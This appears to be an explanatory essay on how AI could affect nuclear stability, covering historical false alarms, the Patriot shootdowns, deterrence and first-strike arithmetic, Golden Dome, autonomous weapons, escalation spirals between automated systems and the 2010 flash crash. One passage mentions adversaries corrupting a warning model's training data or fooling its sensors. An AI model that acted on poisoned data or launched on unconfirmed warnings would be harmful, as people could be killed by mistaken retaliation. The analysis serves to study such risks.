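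| Arrangement | Real alarms in a million years | False alarms in a million years | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors, both required | 98 | About 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, both required, with one false alarm in ten from a shared cause | 98 | About 101 | 49% |

The middle row counts two false alarms as a match if they fall in the same year. In practice they would have to fall within the same few minutes, so independent sensors would do even better than this row shows. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would still leave the last figure at about 49%, so the number of sensors matters much less than whether the same thing can fool all of them.

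### One tape and one chip

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a live system. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour, according to a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack. A realistic exercise tape imitates what every sensor would show, so comparing sensors would only have confirmed the mistake, and someone had to look outside the data to find it.

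*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs a similar problem from declassified records. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD, the command that collected data from all the warning sensors, declared that none had detected anything. The Strategic Air Command's display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and a display at the Pentagon showed 200 from submarines.

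Officers at the command posts were convinced the data were false, but they still moved to a more serious emergency conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The incident lasted 33 minutes. The false alarm recurred three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Investigators blamed a 47-cent computer chip that put the digit 2 into messages from NORAD to the other command centres, although this does not explain every number that appeared. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check that the circuits were working, so a routine test had created a new way for the system to fail. Several displays showed missiles, but all the displays depended on the same source. The officers gave the faulty displays a lot of weight even though they could also see data directly from satellites and some radars, which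 showed no attack.

In 1979 and 1980, the command centres also held 1,500 to 2,000 basic conferences a year about possible missiles, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America. The example's rate of "one false alarm in a thousand years" could therefore only describe alarms that remain after many checks. People did much of this checking, which a fully automated system would have to do without them.

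### A threat that may strike the innocent

The possibility of mistaken retaliation also weakens deterrence. The earlier condition, q > B / (B + C), assumed that an attacker who stayed at home would be safe. Let f be the chance, as the potential attacker sees it, that the machine will retaliate by mistake even if there is no attack. Staying at home now has an expected value of −fC instead of zero. The threat deters when

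(1 − q) × B − q × C < −f × C

which rearranges to

q > (B + fC) / (B + C)

False alarms weaken deterrence because a country that might be destroyed even if it doesn't attack has less reason to hold back. In the example where an attacker gains 1 from an unpunished attack and loses 20 from a punished one, the chance of retaliation after an attack must exceed 4.8% to deter it if there is no chance of a false alarm (f). That threshold rises to 14% if f is 10%, and to 52% if f is 50%.

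At ordinary peacetime rates the effect is tiny. An f of one in a thousand raises the threshold by only a tenth of a percentage point. The effect matters if the other side believes the machine is dangerously unreliable, which is more likely with a new system in a crisis. The British MPs in the survey put the chance of an accidental launch by the automated system at about 28%. With the gains and losses in the example, that estimate would put the threshold at about 31%, not far below the 39% chance of nuclear use the MPs expected if NATO crossed the line.

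This also limits Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. The roped climber gives in because giving in ends the danger. If an unreliable machine stays on after the other side backs down, much of the danger remains, so the other side has less reason to back down. To use the risk of an accident as pressure, the owner must be able to reduce that risk once the other side complies, which is hard to do with a machine that nobody can switch off.

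### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. His centre checked warnings from the new Oko satellites before passing them on. The satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes' notice of an attack, compared with about 15 from ground radars. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Oko had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Petrov worked on its software and knew it had flaws.

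A siren went off and a large red screen flashed the word "launch". The system reported first one American missile and eventually five. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts that Petrov later said the system had given the warning its highest level of confidence. He put the odds that the attack was real at fifty-fifty. An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, in Peace Magazine, he judged the alarm false less than five minutes after it began and reported a malfunction.

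His main reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and Physics Today adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radar can't have been much help in those first minutes, because it could not yet have detected missiles launched from the United States.

The probable cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the main American missile field in Montana and the sun were in line at the moment of the alarm. High clouds over Montana could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, producing a flash that resembled the hot gas behind a missile. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to keep natural light out, but near the equinox it let sunlight in. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another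 satellite to watch the same fields from a position so different that the sun could not blind both at once.

It is not clear how close the world came to war that night. Petrov did not control any missiles, and Soviet planners had organised their forces mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A machine programmed to launch on a high-confidence satellite warning would have launched, but one that also required radar confirmation would not have. The case is therefore better evidence against relying on one sensor than against automation in general. Petrov's reasoning would not have exposed the American false alarm of June 1980, when displays showed hundreds of missiles and then thousands, as he would have expected in a real attack.

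### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew in the area watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was operating in "autonomous mode" because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. This meant that the battery was working without its normal links to other units, but the crew still decided whether to fire.

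According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary, the Patriot tracked the Tornado, and a symbol on the crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. The Patriot sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The track now met all the criteria for a missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams, died before they could eject.

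The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) gives the missile crew 60 seconds to decide, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. The system's criteria for identifying missiles were very broad because the programmers had tried to cover missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the airmen to be working normally.

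The unanswered query looked like a second piece of evidence for a missile, although a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would also have failed to answer. Where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles, even a rare equipment failure can account for most unanswered queries, for the same reason that most alarms in the nuclear example are false.

In early April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who according to The Register (2004) was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The system had again mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile, and people had again made the final decision to fire. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) also reports that an American jet fired on a Patriot radar in a separate incident.

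US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado's loss and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. Army researchers cited by Horowitz and colleagues instead blamed a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units. Both may be right, because if the procedures require a crew to act on the system's label, a crew following them will repeat the system's mistakes. Training crews to be more sceptical would help only if the rules also gave them grounds to hold fire and they had enough time and information to check the label.

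These mistakes continued after 2003. According to New Lines Magazine, a US Navy ship mistook an American fighter over the Red Sea for a missile in December 2024 and shot it down, though both aircrew ejected safely.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

It is unclear whether a learned model could do better than the Patriot's broad criteria. Armed forces have plenty of data on missile tests, space launches and sunlight on clouds, but none on a real nuclear missile attack. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train a warning model on simulated attacks.

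A simulation contains only what its designers thought of. If every simulated attack involves hundreds of missiles, the model may learn to dismiss a small one. If the simulated clouds never line up with the sun, the model won't have trained on a flash like the one in 1983. Testing the model on more output from the same simulator can't reveal either problem, because the test data would contain the same mistakes as the training data. A high confidence score wouldn't help either, because it measures how well the signal fits what the model has learned, which may be wrong.

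Real-world operation is a fairer test, but a very slow one. To show with 95% confidence that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in a thousand years, its owner would need about 3,000 years without a false alarm. Twenty years without one would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 14% a year. Engineers can test individual parts far more often, but those tests might miss a failure that depends on how the parts work together.

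An adversary might also cause errors on purpose. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report on workshops where many experts worried that an adversary could corrupt a model's training data or manipulate what its sensors pick up. Deception might hide a real attack or fake one. It also undermines the arithmetic, which treats false alarms as accidents that occur at a steady rate, because an adversary would choose the worst moment and try to deceive both sensors together.

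### Too much trust and too little

When a machine can be wrong, its operators have to judge when to believe it, and automation bias makes this harder. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people without an automated aid did better at a monitoring task than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed problems that it failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when their training and completely reliable instruments contradicted it. These were laboratory tasks in simulated flight, so they don't show how often a nuclear watch officer would make the same mistake. But the Patriot investigations suggest that real crews can make such mistakes too.

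People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and colleagues describe research by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that people often preferred a human forecaster to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better. After a mistake, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person.

Horowitz's 2026 article combines these two tendencies in a theory of how trust changes over time. In the "automation bias" period, people expect more from a new technology than it can deliver. He considers this the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability, since a government might give a warning algorithm too much responsibility and its operators might stop looking for errors. The "trust gap" follows disappointments or accidents. The technology has improved by then, but people still doubt it and may ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm.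 In the "calibrated" period, people have learned from experience what to expect from the technology.

The theory is a sketch of a pattern that has not been measured, and Horowitz says individuals and organisations will differ. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI are especially likely to be overconfident in it, so training may shorten the first period. He also suggests that slightly too much distrust could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

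A radiologist can learn how far to trust a scanner by checking its results against patients' later diagnoses. It is harder to see how missile-warning officers could learn how far to trust their systems, because they have test launches and false alarms to learn from but no real attacks.

### The case for better warning

Governments still have good reason to change their old warning systems, since the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all happened without modern AI. In the opening example, a tool that removed nine out of ten false alarms would raise the share of real ones from 9% to about 50%, much more than better detection could. Depp and Scharre argue that AI could reduce nuclear risk in this way if designers combine its speed and precision with human judgement.

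They also ask whether the United States should require two independent algorithms, trained on different data, to agree. This would extend the principle of dual phenomenology from sensors to software. It would help against a flaw in one model, but not against a training tape that fed the same false attack to both. They also point out that if an algorithm detects a missile being fuelled, the word "fueling" on the screen may lead an analyst to look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" presents a conclusion as if it were an observation.

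Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections human analysts might miss. Combining sources could expose a faulty sensor, because its readings would not match the others. It could also create a new shared weakness if operators stopped looking at the separate readings. Keeping those readings visible would preserve some of the benefit of several sensors.

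So far there is too little operating experience to settle the matter. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was still working on areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear communications, but it was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp saw modest progress in China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That agreement covers the decision to use the weapons, but it leaves open how much of the warning behind the decision could come from a machine.

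Faster software might also give people more time. Horowitz argues that recognising a launch sooner could leave leaders more of the flight time to think carefully, and make them less likely to act hastily on a false warning. In a case like Petrov's, an extra ten minutes might be enough for radar to confirm or rule out a satellite's warning. But if a government uses the faster warning to respond sooner, before radar can detect a missile, it again relies on one sensor.

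## Speed and the incentive to strike first

A government may respond to a warning before confirming it because it fears what will happen if it waits. Schelling analysed this fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Neither wants to shoot, but if either suspects that the other is about to fire in self-defence, his safest choice is to fire first.

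### When waiting costs more than attacking

Suppose that peace costs a country nothing. If it strikes first, it destroys many of the enemy's weapons and suffers 60 units of damage from the rest. If the enemy strikes first, it suffers 100. Let p be the chance, as the country's leaders see it, that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting then costs 100 × p on average, while striking costs 60 whatever the enemy was planning. Striking is cheaper when

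p > 60 / 100 = 60%

The figures are illustrative, but the comparison is Schelling's. He weighed the loss from attacking by mistake against the loss from waiting by mistake. Here, attacking by mistake loses 60, because the country could have had peace, and waiting by mistake loses an extra 40, because striking would have reduced the loss from 100 to 60. Striking and waiting therefore have the same expected loss when the odds of an enemy attack are 60 to 40, or a 60% chance.

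Schelling tried to model the intuition that such fears feed on each other, with each side afraid of the other's fear, and at first could not. He gave each side a known chance of attacking for no good reason, such as madness or an accident, and let both sides work out what to do. In his example, the peace held if that chance was below 50% on each side, and both attacked at once if it was above 50%, with no gradual build-up in between. If both rivals are calm and know the odds, worrying about each other's worries gives them no extra reason to attack.

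When Schelling added an imperfect warning system to his model, fear built up gradually. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but gives more false alarms, such as mistaking seagulls for bombers. A country that becomes more worried will make its system more sensitive, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same. Schelling showed that two evenly matched rivals could both gain by agreeing to have no warning systems, provided that they valued peace more than winning by surprise. But each side can see the other's radars without seeing the rules for interpreting their signals, so neither could check that the other had kept a promise to make its system less sensitive. Rivals would have the same trouble checking the rules in an automated response system.

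### Fast attack, fast retaliation and fast defence

The threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first. Faster weapons can raise or lower it, depending on which loss they change and for whom.

Suppose a country buys missiles so fast and accurate that they can destroy most of the enemy's weapons on the ground. Its losses from striking first fall from 60 to 20, and the chance of enemy attack at which it would strike first falls from 60% to 20%. If its leaders believed there was a 30% chance that the enemy was about to attack, they would have waited before but would now strike. The enemy can make the same calculation, so it has more reason to expect an attack and may decide to strike first itself.

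The prospect of retaliation weakens the incentive to strike first. If the enemy's weapons would survive a surprise attack and hit back, striking first might bring a loss of 95, which is almost as bad as being struck. The threshold rises to 95%, so leaders can wait until they are nearly certain of an attack. Speed matters for weapons that must launch before the enemy's warheads land, but weapons that can survive don't need it, since a hidden submarine can fire back a day later.

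The effect of a fast defence depends on what it protects. Schelling compared defending Chicago with defending American bombers and missiles. An even chance of saving the city from one very large bomb would be discouraging, but a defence that saved a large share of the missiles could guarantee a ruinous reply. Forcing the enemy to triple the size of its attack would do little for Chicago, because the enemy might build more missiles. It would do more for the missile force, because a larger attack is harder to hide from warning sensors. In one of his examples, a country has 200 missiles and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them, so the enemy needs about 200 missiles to reduce the force to 100. Interceptors that stop half of the incoming missiles would raise that number to about 490.

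Defending a whole country can be dangerous because the defence works much better after its owner has struck first. If a rival has 400 warheads and the shield can stop 50, an all-out attack by the rival still gets 350 through. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads, only 40 are left to fire back, and the shield can stop them all. The shield might therefore reduce the harm from being struck first only from 100 to 95, while reducing the harm from striking first from 60 to 20. The owner's threshold for striking first would then fall from 60% to about 21%. A shield that halved both harms would have left the threshold at 60%, so the danger comes from combining a national defence with strong attack forces.

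| What becomes faster | Change in the example | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the enemy's weapons | The owner's cost of striking first falls from 60 to 20 | 20% for the owner |
| Retaliation | The rival's cost of striking first rises from 60 to 95 | 95% for the rival |
| Defence of missile forces | More missiles survive, so the rival's cost of striking first rises towards 95 | Up to 95% for the rival |
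| Defence of cities, with strong attack forces | The owner's cost of striking first falls to 20, and of being struck first to 95 | 21% for the owner |

In the RAND study *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how American and Soviet forces would each fare by striking first and by waiting. Kent and Thaler (1990) added missile defences in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*. They concluded that both countries could build enough defences to protect themselves against a third country's missiles, an unauthorised launch or an accident without undermining stability. The first phase of the American defences then under discussion seemed to exceed that level. Like the example above, these studies are calculations, and no government has ever revealed its threshold.

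In an ordinary year, no sensible leader would put the chance of an imminent attack anywhere near 20%. The threshold matters in a severe crisis, when estimates might rise that high.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning lets a country threaten retaliation even if its missiles are vulnerable. An enemy that expects the silos to be empty when its warheads arrive has little reason to target them, so it is deterred almost as much as if the missiles could survive an attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how the pressure to launch early grew during the Cold War, when both superpowers built missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. One such missile could destroy several others in their silos, which made a first strike more attractive and waiting more frightening.

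The drawback is that leaders must act on an alarm. In the earlier example of a good warning system with one sensor, an alarm was real 9% of the time in a calm year and 91% of the time in a crisis. The calm-year figure is below all the thresholds above. The crisis figure is above 20% and 60% but below 95%, so leaders would have reason to wait if the other side could retaliate in force. If their own submarines are also safe, they lose very little by waiting. The comparison is only rough, because launching after the enemy's missiles have left saves less than striking before. Leaders should therefore want more certainty than these thresholds suggest.

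Shorter missile flight times make waiting harder. Suppose sensors need five minutes to detect and confirm an attack, and crews need another five to receive an order and launch. A 30-minute flight leaves leaders 20 minutes to decide, a 15-minute flight leaves five, and a ten-minute flight leaves none. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need 15 or more to assess the attack and order a reply. A government in that position could rely on forces that can survive the attack. If it had none, it could delegate the decision in advance to officers or give it to a machine.

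Faster conventional war could have the same effect. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government might fear that an enemy using AI would defeat it too quickly for it to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or predelegation in advance. But he also notes a reason to doubt this: nuclear planners already prepare for sudden conventional defeat.

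The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) urges nuclear states to move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. The threshold implies that this is safe only for a state whose weapons can survive an attack. A state without such weapons would no longer face a deadline for deciding whether to retaliate, but it would also lose part of its deterrent.

### Golden Dome

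In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a system, since named Golden Dome, to protect the whole United States against missile attack by any adversary, including Russia and China. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, explained its first stage in September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this stage would connect existing weapons and sensors by 2028 to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state. A second stage would add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons, by 2035. The Space Force is also developing orbital interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

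The first stage could make a crisis more stable. If American leaders expect to survive a surprise attack, they have less reason to launch on warning or to automate retaliation. A defence against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea also resembles the limited defence that Kent and Thaler thought compatible with stability.

A shield that could stop much of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would worry Moscow and Beijing more. They would have to consider how many of their remaining missiles would get through after an American first strike had destroyed most of the arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* argues that American defences were becoming better able to weaken Russian and Chinese retaliation even before Trump's order. Rivals also cannot be sure that a shield will remain limited, since the sensors and command network built for its first stage could serve a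 larger shield.

Some supporters want the combination of attack and defence that lowers the threshold. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Peters (2026) proposes offensive strike options and missile defence, and rejects mutual vulnerability as a basis for policy. He argues that any two of three equal nuclear powers could together disarm the third. This is a real problem for calculations that assume only two sides. But his remedy would give Beijing and Moscow more reason to fear an American first strike, and perhaps more reason to work together.

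Researchers publishing with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, disagree about Golden Dome. One article predicts that a comprehensive shield would undermine strategic stability, while another, which supports the programme, lists a guaranteed American second strike among the programme's aims. Both could be right, because interceptors that protect missile bases might also protect cities.

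*Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that China or Russia would be unlikely to launch a massive first strike in response to a US decision to build the shield, and more likely to develop weapons to get past it. This is persuasive for peacetime, when neither country has much reason to expect an imminent attack, but less convincing for a crisis once the shield is working. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, judged the strategic consequences of such a shield unclear. They depend on how capable an adversary thinks the defence is and how that adversary responds, the office says in a passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

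Congress may never pay for the larger version. Guetlein's estimate is $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting all of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Senate appropriators cut the latest request in November (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the same week that work was continuing with money the programme had already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

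### How far defences deter by denial

Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*, quotes Guetlein describing the shield as "layered, integrated, and automated". This description does not make clear whether a person would approve each shot. An interceptor in orbit would have only a few minutes to hit a missile while its engines were still burning, leaving very little time for approval.

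Whether such a defence deters depends on how many missiles an attacker can send and how many have to get through. Suppose it stops each missile 90% of the time. An attacker that fires ten still has about a 65% chance of landing at least one, and one nuclear warhead can destroy a city. An attacker that fires 100 can expect about ten to get through. The Congressional Budget Office, as quoted by DefenseScoop, warned that a full-scale attack by a peer could overwhelm even the large system it had costed. It added that a defence able to engage every missile would not necessarily defeat them all, because no defence works perfectly.

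A surprise attack on a country's leaders is easier to deter, because the attacker needs it to succeed completely. If the leaders survive, they can order retaliation, and this threat of punishment is largely why denial works here. Even a defence that works half the time makes the attack a bad gamble, and sending more missiles to compensate makes it easier to detect.

Past long-range defences give little support for more ambitious claims. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) lists American projects from Nike-Zeus in the 1950s to the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system of recent decades. The military never fully deployed most of them, and none has proved effective in battle. Cost also favours the attacker. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, Guetlein told senators that firing interceptors worth millions of dollars at much cheaper weapons could not work over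 the long term.

An effective defence may encourage its owner to take risks. Bermant (2026), in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, makes this argument about American anti-missile batteries in the Middle East. If he is right, such a defence could discourage attacks on its owner and still lead to more wars.

### Autonomous weapons and confidence in retaliation

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons would undermine stability by starting an arms race and by making crises more dangerous. Speed would drive the arms race. A drone that does not have to wait for a radio command can react sooner than a remotely controlled one, so each military has a reason to remove the human operator if it thinks a rival will. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that his country would not delegate lethal authority to machines but conceded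 that competition with a less cautious rival might force new decisions. The technology would also spread easily, because much of it comes from civilian industry and anyone who steals the software can copy it.

Altmann and Sauer expect swarms of drones to favour whoever attacks first in a crisis. Swarms are cheap, put no pilots at risk, and can attack from many directions at once. If two opposing swarms are close together, each may have to react to signs of an attack within a split second or face destruction. The danger could also spread to nuclear forces, since small drones might attack antennas, sensors or air intakes, and other autonomous systems might help hunt submarines. Even if nobody expected to disarm a rival this way, the possibility would make both sides more nervous.

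This argument is mostly theoretical. Altmann and Sauer cite a 2016 demonstration in which 103 small American drones flew as a swarm and made collective decisions, but this did not show how a swarm would perform in battle. They accept that the danger of mutual escalation would not arise if only one side had such weapons. A swarm that destroys aircraft on a runway makes a conventional first strike more attractive, but it changes the nuclear threshold only if it also reduces the enemy's ability to retaliate. A drone carrying a few hundred grams of explosive might damage a radar, but it could not break open a missile silo. Autonomous weapons that guarded missile bases could even make a first strike less attractive.

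Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less it has to gain from AI that offers speed or endurance but is somewhat less reliable. This may help explain the Pentagon's reluctance to automate nuclear tasks. In 2016, for example, the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Horowitz thinks North Korea or Pakistan, which may feel more vulnerable, could find automation more tempting.

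Russia fits this argument less well. It has missile submarines and mobile missiles, but Putin has also announced the uncrewed nuclear torpedo Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia seeing itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so depending more on nuclear weapons early in a war. He also suggests that autocrats may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers. Both explanations apply to Russia, so its behaviour cannot show which is correct. Horowitz calls the link between confidence and automation an empirical question for the years ahead.

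The two arguments are compatible. Horowitz's theory predicts that some governments would automate more if autonomous weapons made them doubt that their nuclear forces would survive. That doubt would depend largely on whether AI can find the weapons that governments hide.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Mobile missiles travel on trucks, which can move before an attack arrives. Drones could watch large areas for long periods, and software could combine their images with other intelligence fast enough to follow the trucks almost in real time. But the attacker also has to send each position to a weapon and get the weapon there. After 20 minutes, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of its last reported position, an area of up to 560 square kilometres. A five-minute delay reduces the area to about 35 square kilometres. Tracking is therefore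 much more dangerous when the attacker also has fast weapons.

An attacker would have to do this for every launcher at about the same time, while the defender tried to hide them. Suppose there are 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, five would survive, and if the chances are independent, the attacker has less than a 1% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99% per launcher, that chance is only about 37%. Horowitz thinks so many possible failures would make most attackers hesitate. But a missile shield could weaken that protection, because a limited shield has its best chance of success against only a few missiles.

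Submarines are harder to find. A navy could place sensors in narrow waters that submarines must pass through, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and use AI to choose where to search and to pick out faint patterns in ocean data. The US Office of Naval Research ran Task Force Ocean, a project to train software to track submarines better than people can. However, uncrewed underwater vehicles have little room for batteries and equipment, and signals travel badly through seawater. Horowitz expects that finding even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known routes, would require a very large number of sensors and advances in several technologies besides AI.

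The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that AI could overcome part of this problem. It suggests that by the mid-2030s AI might make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, so that a country with a lead in AI could realistically attempt a disarming strike. Cheaper hardware would weaken the objection that covering the ocean would take too many sensors, but it would not by itself make signals travel better underwater. The paper's claim is also an untested forecast.

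For now, the public evidence that AI can locate a large and varied nuclear force is weak, which counts against the strongest version of Altmann and Sauer's nuclear argument. States with small arsenals that depend on a few mobile launchers have more reason to worry. The public evidence on submarines is mostly engineering arguments, because navies keep their best detection methods secret.

Schelling thought the United States had to look for a way to detect submarines in case the Soviet Union found one first, but should also hope that nobody succeeded, because both sides were less afraid when neither could find the other's submarines. But because the search is secret, a government cannot see its rival's failures and may lose confidence in its own submarines even if nobody can find them. On Horowitz's account, it would then have more reason to automate.

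## Automated systems reacting to each other

When two rivals have both automated their responses, their systems will react to each other in a crisis. Both systems may work exactly as intended and still turn a small clash into a large one. More reliable parts would not prevent this, because it can happen without any part failing. The false alarm of June 1980, by contrast, was caused by a faulty chip.

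### How replies multiply

Suppose Country A answers every action against it with one a times as strong, and Country B answers with one b times as strong. If B starts with an action of strength 1, A's reply has strength a, B's answer to that has strength a × b, and so on. Each full round multiplies the strength by a × b, so the exchange grows when

a × b > 1

and dies away when the product is below 1. The table shows what happens to an action of strength 1 if both sides use the same factor.

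| Number of replies | Each reply 1.2 times the last | Each reply 0.9 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 237 | 0.04 |
| 60 | About 56,000 | 0.002 |

Restraint by one side may not be enough. If B always replies with 20% less than it received (b = 0.8) but A replies with 50% more (a = 1.5), the product is 1.2 and the exchange still grows. The fighting would die down only if B kept its replies below two-thirds of what it received.

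Escalation can happen even if neither government wants it. Both might program their systems to reply exactly in kind, but if each system overestimates the damage by 20%, a and b are both 1.2 in practice. The same thing happens if planners add a fifth more missiles to make up for those that miss, and the enemy counts launches instead of hits. Engineers could test either system for years without noticing the problem, because tests on a range don't include an opponent that fires back.

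Speed, which is not in the formula, determines how many replies fit into the time a person needs to understand what is happening and intervene. Suppose that takes five minutes. If the sides reply once an hour, there will be at most one reply before someone intervenes. If they reply every ten seconds, there will be 30, and with a factor of 1.2 the last will be 237 times as strong as the first action. With a factor of 0.9, faster replies only make the exchange fade sooner, so fast machines are dangerous in this model only if they also overreact.

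The model leaves out several things that would limit or slow an exchange. Weapons are finite. If each side has 100 missiles, the first action is a single missile, and each reply is 1.2 times the size of the last, one side will run out at about the twentieth salvo, so the sixtieth reply in the table could never happen. If the missiles are nuclear, the damage would still be catastrophic. Targets also run out, and an attack that destroys launchers weakens the reply. Missiles take time to arrive, which can slow the whole exchange.

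The least realistic assumption is probably that a and b stay constant. A government may back down as its losses mount, or respond far more strongly once someone has died. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has warned of "wormhole escalation", in which a conflict jumps between levels instead of climbing step by step. Nobody has measured a or b for real forces, so the arithmetic can only show that a spiral is possible.

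### The flash crash of 2010

Programs have reacted to one another in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and recovered most of it within an hour, as Keating (2026) recalls in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. Staff at the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash and published their conclusions that September in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

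Traders were already nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, to protect the fund against a fall in prices. The fund had set the program to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. They soon began selling them, largely to one another, in what the investigators called "hot-potato" trading. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

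This passing around of contracts raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers. By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion. It was not the only seller. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors with longer-term aims sold about 80,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, while buyers with similar aims took only about 50,000.

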